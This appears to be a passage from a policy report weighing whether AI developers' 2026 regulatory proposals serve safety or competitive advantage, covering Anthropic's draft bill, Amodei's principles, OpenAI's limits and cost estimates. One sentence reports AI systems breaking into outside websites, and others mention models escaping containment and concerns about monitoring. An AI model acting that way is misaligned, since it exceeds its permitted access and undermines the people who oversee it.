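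According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

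Hashim judged Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would set standards for them. Both bills would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim did prefer Anthropic's provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated research.

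The draft also fell short of Anthropic's own proposals in June. Amodei had suggested private evaluators that the government would authorize and inspect, which is a much stronger check than self-certification. A law that only Congress could update also seems poorly suited to a technology that Amodei says moves too fast for Congress.

Safety advocates reacted angrily to Anthropic's leaked AI bill. Gold (2026) described the company as on the defensive in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that it would change the text. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough".

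In his December post, Amodei accepted responsibility for two mistakes: Anthropic had presented the text in a form that looked like a complete bill, and the preemption clause was too broad. He had not read the draft himself, because he saw it as a quick response to requests from congressional offices and only one piece of a larger law.

Amodei disputed the idea that requiring a court's approval makes a law weak. He argued that an agency that has to explain itself to a court tends to be more rigorous than one with unlimited discretion, which can be lax because nobody makes it justify its decisions. That may be true of routine decisions, but it is less reassuring in an emergency, when a court case takes time and the model may already be in use.

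### The five principles of November 30

Amodei set out five principles for legislation in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Parekh (2026) describes them in some detail in *AI*, a newsletter on the technology industry.

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess each frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, and not only before they sell it. They would disclose serious incidents.
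2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private testers they license, would examine the models. The government could block a release or stop a training run, following a defined administrative process.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with the same access as employees would check that safety practices work as the company describes, much as bank examiners do.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.
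5. **Pacing the frontier.** A qualified agency would hold back any model that reached a set level of capability without safety and security measures to match.

The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own models. Even if building a model took no time, that wait would allow at most about 26 generations a year, and the proposed law's 90-day wait would allow about four. The law would therefore restrict Anthropic much more than its voluntary rule does.

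For the fifth principle, Amodei considered in September either capping the computing power that companies use for research on more capable models or setting capability thresholds. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. However, the agency would need reliable tests of capability, and computing power is easier to measure.

Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a license to train a model. That puts Anthropic near the position of OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, who proposed licenses three years earlier, in 2023, and later abandoned the idea.

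Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they obeyed the rules. The table shows how Anthropic's position changed in less than six months.

| | June framework | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government could stop | A release | A release or continued use | A release or a training run |
| How it would decide | By a process with safeguards against misuse | By asking a federal court | By a defined administrative process |
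| Who would examine models | Evaluators who meet set standards | Evaluators who certify themselves | Agencies or licensed testers, plus embedded evaluators |
| State laws on frontier AI | Displaced only by a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Displaced | Mostly free to go further |

In his December post, Amodei repeats the November position and promises that Anthropic will support bills that fit it. The company might not write another bill, but it will propose amendments to bills that don't fit the position.

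### What OpenAI asks for

On September 21, the week before the White House accord, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for compatible national and international standards, common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents. Altman took the same message to the UN Security Council two days later. OpenAI also asked Congress that month for mandatory national rules on testing.

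OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay that Altman and Brockman published on November 30, has a more ambitious goal but is less specific about how to reach it. It proposes limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". AI companies would agree on a series of thresholds, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

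OpenAI suggests perplexity as a common measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. For example, a model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Companies would have to test their models on the same text, because some text is easier to predict. A good score also doesn't show what a model will do with its abilities, so a perplexity limit could not replace tests for particular dangers.

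Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that did not. Parekh adds that they give governments no role and propose no waiting period. Altman and Brockman argue that careful companies would fall behind without shared rules. This is the usual argument for a binding law, but their essay asks companies for a commitment instead. OpenAI's September request to Congress remains its clearest support for compulsory rules.

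### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia

On November 30 Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chair, endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. He said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". Supporting this aim commits Google to much less than Amodei's principles would.

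Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told *Axios* that week that "there is no path forward without regulation". Microsoft did not sign the White House accord.

Meta has been the most consistent opponent of binding rules among the large developers. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta did join the White House accord, which was easier to reconcile with its rejection of government review.

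Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that separate rules in each state would bring the industry to a halt. He also signed the accord and sat beside Trump at the White House that day. Huang and Amodei disagree most about China, where Nvidia wants to sell chips and Amodei wants strict limits on exports. A cap on computing power would have threatened Nvidia's sales at home as well. Parekh notes that the capability thresholds Amodei now prefers would not directly reduce demand for chips.

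### Where legislation stands in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. Besides audits and incident reports, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require model descriptions, risk-management plans and continuing risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The White House's proposed national framework (2026) has not become law either.

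The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal agency, already tests some models, but developers submit them voluntarily. Binding rules come from state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. Trump could veto it, and Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in each house to override him. Amodei expects the next few months to be intense for AI legislation and says he will take part personally, in Washington and in the states.

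## Whether the AI developers' proposals serve safety or the developers

David Sacks bases his charge of regulatory capture on the cost of compliance. He wrote on November 30 that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a company sells a single family of models. VandeHei and Allen also quote his view that such rules do "not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

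Sacks also objects to the threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations. The leading models use about a hundred times as many, or 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes part of an October post in which he wrote that some of Anthropic's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that its draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

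Critics who want strict regulation have different complaints. Karpf argues that no industry should set the terms of its own regulation, whatever its leaders intend. In his view, Amodei asks only for rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as a requirement that competitors adopt the tests and audits it already uses.

The timing also made people suspicious. An Associated Press story on ABC News pointed out in September that the warnings came just before the midterm elections and the companies' expected share listings, when the companies needed new capital. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said talk of existential risk drew attention away from existing dangers, such as the use of AI to kill people in war.

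### The developers' reply

Anthropic's framework exempts small companies. Its duties apply only to developers that meet a computation threshold and have either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Chen Yuli (2026), writing for the Chinese business site Huxiu, counts only five companies that meet both conditions: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

The heaviest duties would therefore fall on Anthropic and its closest competitors. The proposed speed limit on self-improvement would most restrict the company whose models are best at building their successors, which may well be Anthropic.

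Anthropic also asks to remain liable for harm. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its June framework that obeying a federal law should not give a developer immunity or even a presumption in its favor. Philip Morris, by contrast, was ready to give up FDA regulation altogether to keep its protection from lawsuits.

Amodei writes that he was working on the risks of AI by 2016, long before Anthropic existed. This makes it unlikely that he invented the concern to hurt competitors, but it does not show that he would choose safety over the company's interests when the two conflict.

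Anthropic's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. Anthropic went public on November 19, and Amodei published his most demanding proposals eleven days later. If the warnings had been only a way to sell shares, he would have had little reason, once the shares were sold, to ask for a law that could stop Anthropic's training runs.

### What the rules might cost

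There is no reliable public estimate of what Anthropic's framework would cost a developer, so the figures here are assumptions. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. At that salary, a team of 25 to run tests, write reports and deal with evaluators would cost $10 million a year. A much larger program might cost $50 million.

The table shows these costs as a share of revenue. The first row uses annual revenue of $50 billion, roughly what the largest developers now take in.

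| Developer | Annual revenue | $10 million program | $50 million program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Developer just above the revenue test | $500 million | 2% | 10% |
| Startup, if only computation counted | $20 million | 50% | 250% |

Sacks is right that a fixed cost would burden small developers far more than large ones. It would be 100 times as large a share of revenue for the developer just above the line as for the leading one. But some of the cost would grow with the company, because a larger developer has more models to test and more computers to protect. If the leading developer had to spend $100 million and the smaller one $10 million, they would spend 0.2 percent and 2 percent of their revenue, a tenfold difference.

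The revenue test matters most for the startup, which would pay nothing unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. Anthropic has also raised the revenue cutoff, which favors small firms. Its earlier proposal for a transparency law suggested around $100 million, according to PPC Land's *anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier ai models*. A $10 million program would cost a firm at that cutoff 10 percent of its revenue, compared with 2 percent at $500 million. But the earlier proposal required less, so it would also have cost less.

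A sharp cutoff at $500 million in revenue might lead some developers to avoid growing past it, which would protect the leaders from middle-sized challengers. Suppose a developer keeps 10 percent of its revenue as profit. Just below the cutoff, it earns almost $50 million and pays nothing to comply. Once it crosses the cutoff, a $10 million compliance program cuts its profit to about $40 million, and it must reach $600 million in revenue to earn $50 million again. With a $50 million program, it would have to reach $1 billion. Congress could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties as revenue rises.

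A newcomer competing at the frontier would probably meet the research-spending test before it had much revenue. For that company, $10 million is at most 1 percent of its research budget. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. Having to spend that much is a much greater barrier to entry than an audit.

Waiting for approval could hurt a newcomer more than paying fees. If a startup spends $1 billion a year and must wait three months for permission to release its first model, it spends $250 million during the wait with nothing to sell. An established developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits. Quick decisions and enough government staff would therefore help competition more than cheaper audits.

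Sacks's point about custom models is harder to settle. If every variant needed a $100,000 assessment, a company with 200 variants would pay $20 million, while one with four large models would pay $400,000. The framework would require a new public report only when a model is materially more capable than the developer's earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards, so most variants would not need one. But it leaves open whether a company that adapts someone else's large model must count the original training toward the computation threshold. A bill would have to specify this, or many ordinary businesses could pass the threshold without training a large model themselves.

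### A threshold that stays still and one that rises

Sacks's prediction about Silicon Valley would probably come true if the law relied only on a fixed computation threshold. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10²⁵ calculations would then take about 7 million chip-hours and cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can already afford. If the price of computation halved every two years, the same training would cost less than $1 million after eight years.

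A threshold that rose with the compute used in the largest training run might keep the number of companies covered fairly small. If the law set it at one hundredth of that compute, the threshold would start at 10²⁵ operations and rise to 10²⁶ once the largest run reached 10²⁸.

A rising computation threshold could exempt the models the law was meant to cover. A model does not become safer because a competitor has trained a larger one, and Anthropic expects that developers may need less computation to build a dangerous model as methods improve. The framework suggests that lawmakers might eventually use a test of capability instead, and it proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

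The revenue test has a similar weakness. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about small models that people can download and alter. Exempting companies with low revenue is the best answer to Sacks, but it would let a company with $20 million in revenue release such a model without taking on any of the framework's duties.

If Congress paid for the tests, as it paid for meat inspection in 1906, it could cover more developers without driving out small ones. In its framework, Anthropic proposes government or pooled funding for evaluators and suggests that a government agency might eventually do the evaluations itself. A company that wanted to raise its rivals' compliance costs would have had good reason to leave those suggestions out.

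### Cooperation and antitrust law

Amodei wants developers to coordinate the pace of AI, but US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. In his September essay he wrote that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled these discussions. Sacks replied that developers should stop pretending the law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". The conservative commentator Erick Erickson quotes both remarks in his Alpena News column *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) and considers Amodei's sentence the best evidence for the charge.

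Officials can supervise talks without suspending the law, so Amodei's sentence is not by itself a request for an exemption. But developers could profit from an agreement to slow down. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending about $19.5 billion a year on research. If every developer cut research spending by a tenth and none lost customers, Anthropic would save almost $2 billion a year. Customers would wait longer for better models, and companies that rely on those models would lose too.

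The same agreement might also prevent a disaster, so its effect on profits does not show why a developer wants it. Who would set the pace of development is better evidence of motive. Under Amodei's November principles, an agency would decide when to hold back a model, so a company that complied would be obeying the agency rather than conspiring with its rivals. OpenAI's essay leaves the limits to the developers, which makes its proposal much more vulnerable to the charge that it would create a cartel. OpenAI's representatives had already told reporters in September that the company had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development, according to the Associated Press.

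Developers could share test results and reports of dangerous incidents without discussing prices, customers or release dates. A narrow antitrust exemption for such sharing would be much easier to defend than one that let companies agree on how fast to compete.

### Who the evaluators would work for

Karpf compares the evaluators that Amodei wants to place inside AI companies to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He asks who would pay them, and argues that they would depend on the developer if it paid them well, but would eventually apply for a job there if they earned a fifth as much as the developer's employees beside them. He argues that bank examiners can better resist this pressure because the government requires banks to accept them and can impose large fines.

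Sacks also says that METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Erickson makes a broader version of this complaint. Two early investors in Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, have paid for a good deal of AI safety advocacy. In Yandle's terms, some of the Baptists have invested in the bootlegger. But people who feared AI might well both fund safety groups and invest in the developer they considered most careful, so their donations don't show that the advocacy is a commercial scheme.

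Anthropic's June framework proposes several ways to keep evaluators independent of AI developers. It suggests that evaluators disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs in the industry. An agency could also rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that developers could not choose a lenient one.

The October draft omitted most of this and let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X, in a post Hashim quotes, that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. If Bullock is right, audits under the draft would cost less than Sacks fears but do little for safety. A law that set real standards for evaluators would address Bullock's concern but strengthen Sacks's objection by making audits more expensive, which is another reason for the public to pay some of the cost.

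### What the developers gave up without a law

Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company has begun working with embedded evaluators, in addition to its 14-day wait between models. Parekh notes that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September.

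These steps have drawbacks for the companies. Erickson estimates that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. A six-week delay could use up about a third of that lead if the developers of open models kept working at full speed. Anthropic's closest rival had also paused that fall, which may have reduced what Anthropic lost. A delay can also benefit a company, for example by giving engineers time to fix a fault that would have embarrassed it after release. How much OpenAI lost by pausing depends on how long the pause lasted and what the company did with its computers in the meantime.

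The developers kept far more than they gave up. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of both companies believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Both companies still intend to build more capable models. Karpf points out that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's share listing. Anthropic can also end its evaluators' access at any time, because no law requires that access.

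None of this proves bad faith. A developer may sincerely want a law because some precautions cost too much to take alone, as in the example of the two firms and the safeguard. Amodei's "Race to the Top" and his belief that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first also give him reasons to stay at the frontier. But a company that only wanted to reduce public pressure might take the same steps. It would be better evidence of good faith if Anthropic kept its waiting period and its evaluators after public alarm had faded, especially if its competitors had neither.

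Both companies have still done more than Philip Morris, which refused to drop the word "light" until the law required it. The six-week delay is also a more definite sacrifice than anything DuPont made between 1981 and 1985, when it nearly abandoned its research on substitutes.

### Counting capture in news reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture across the whole industry. They listed 27 ways companies can gain influence over regulation, grouped into five categories, and searched 100 news articles for them by hand. They used 25 articles to check the list and 75, all from Reuters, to measure how often each way appeared. They found 249 instances in the 100 articles.

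The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and evasion of laws on matters such as privacy, copyright and competition. The arguments most often used with them were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape or harms the national interest. Sacks and Trump use similar arguments against Anthropic's proposals. The findings therefore support the experts who told Wei and colleagues that they mainly feared weak rules, and offer little support for the charge that developers want strict rules to keep out startups. However, Anthropic also appeals to the national interest when it asks for limits on chip exports to China.

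Birhane and colleagues consider capture an emergency, but they call their study mainly descriptive and do not claim to measure how much capture occurs. Their count depends partly on what reporters choose to cover, and reporters may miss a quiet meeting that changed a law but write several stories about a public threat that achieved nothing.

How a company lobbies is also weak evidence of its motive. It can meet a regulator privately to ask for a stricter rule or a weaker one, and it may want a stricter rule because it fears the harm or because it hopes to hurt a rival.

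### Where the comparison with CFCs and cigarettes fails

Like the AI developers, DuPont and Philip Morris led their markets and asked for regulation at a time of public alarm. All wanted to avoid rules that differed from place to place. But AI differs from CFCs and cigarettes in ways that affect how to judge the developers' motives.

DuPont expected to sell more profitable substitutes once governments restricted CFCs, but AI developers have no safer substitute to sell. A safer model is the same kind of product with more testing and stronger safeguards, and a law that slowed the development of frontier models would delay the developers' next product. This weakens the argument that they propose regulation to gain a competitive advantage. Anthropic still has a smaller advantage of the same kind, because it already does much of the testing it wants the law to require and has built its reputation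 on safety.

Scientists had measured the harm from cigarettes long before Philip Morris asked for regulation, and the ozone hole was already visible when DuPont did. The worst harms from AI have been forecast but have not happened. AI systems have broken into outside websites, but in October Chen found no publicly disclosed incident severe enough to meet the draft's threshold for blocking a model. A company that asks for rules now is acting earlier than DuPont or Philip Morris did, which is a point in its favor.

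Uncertainty about the harm also gives developers more power to define it. Anthropic's framework covers four catastrophic dangers and leaves out job losses, biased decisions and military use. Starting with the dangers that could kill the most people would be reasonable, and the framework would leave states free to regulate the rest. But Shoker's complaint has some merit, since one would expect a company that accepted responsibility for harm to also support rules on the harm its products already cause.

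Some of the developers' competitors are partly beyond the reach of US law. Congress can regulate Meta, but it cannot make a Chinese developer wait 90 days or recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar problem by restricting trade with countries that stayed out, but no comparable agreement exists for AI.

If open-weight models are four months behind, a law making US developers wait 60 to 90 days between generations could let foreign competitors close half to three-quarters of the gap in a single generation. The effect would probably be smaller, because developers could do other work during the wait, but a company that wanted only to protect its lead would still take a large risk by asking for this law. Amodei also supports limits on chip exports, which reduce that risk by slowing Chinese developers as well. Erickson thinks the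 real target is Meta, whose open models compete with Anthropic's products, but the proposed duties would apply to both companies.

### The October draft as evidence of motive

The best evidence against Anthropic's account is its own October draft. The draft would have displaced the main state laws on frontier AI, but Amodei says he wants a federal minimum that states can exceed.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that some members of Congress would not vote for a law that placed no limits on regulation. He also said the draft preserved state liability law, took its risk thresholds from California and was never a full list of what Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a draft of this kind becomes the starting point for negotiation. This objection is serious because, if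 Anthropic mainly wanted a strong law, it would have done better to open with one and trade away the state laws only if it had to.

The draft's rules for blocking a model suggest a more specific motive, which is to protect the company from the executive branch. The draft made the Commerce Department go to court to block a model and, Stanciuc reports, barred every other agency and official from suspending one. Mowshowitz notes that the government had already acted against one of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5, in what he calls a "terrible ad hoc fashion". Hashim concludes that the draft came from a company that had been targeted by "a capricious executive branch" and wanted to protect itself.

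This fits the view that firms ask for mild rules to escape strict ones, although officials imposed the strict treatment at their own discretion. Developers and the public can both have good reasons to want protection from arbitrary decisions. Cimino compared the proposed court order to existing emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

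The timing fits the same view. Anthropic was circulating the draft shortly before an election that Democrats won, and Philip Morris had similarly preferred to deal with the Republican Congress of 2001. But Amodei's principles of November 30 dropped most of what critics disliked in the draft. He may have been adjusting to the new Congress, responding to the backlash or stating what he had wanted all along. There is some support for the last explanation, because in 2025 he publicly fought a ban on state AI laws, even though the ban would have freed Anthropic from most of them.

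### The six tests

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When did support begin? | It backed the amended SB 1047 in 2024 and asked for much more in 2026 | It proposed licenses in 2023, rejected approval before release in 2025 and asked for national testing rules in 2026 |
| Did the firm have a substitute ready? | No, but it already did much of the testing | No |
| Does the text favor it over rivals? | Only slightly; it exempts small firms and covers all the leading US developers | Its requests are too general to tell |
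| How did it treat stronger bills? | It helped weaken SB 1047, and its draft was milder than the FRONTIER Act; it then asked for stronger rules | It opposed SB 1047 and separate state rules |
| Who opposed the rule? | Sacks, who thought it too broad; safety advocates, who thought the draft too weak | Trump and others who oppose new AI rules |
| What did it give up before the law required it? | A six-week delay, a waiting period and access for evaluators | A pause in training |

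The competitive explanation is the weakest for Anthropic. The rules it proposes would cost startups nothing in most cases and would bind Anthropic as tightly as its main rivals. They could still help the leading developers against mid-sized ones, particularly if approvals were slow. Sacks's charge would become much more convincing if Anthropic resisted a phased-in revenue test or public funding for audits.

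Concern about the harm best explains Anthropic's support for state laws, its opposition to the 2025 ban on them and its recent delays. The October draft looks more like self-protection. A company can have both motives, and the staff who negotiate with Congress may weigh them differently from the chief executive, who says he had not read the draft.

OpenAI's motives are harder to judge. Its support for binding rules has risen and fallen with the political climate, much as General Motors' support for fuel economy targets did. New evidence of danger in 2026 could also have changed its leaders' minds, and the pause in training suggests that they took the danger seriously. But there is still no one to enforce the limits it has proposed, so OpenAI has not yet committed to a rule that would clearly harm its interests.
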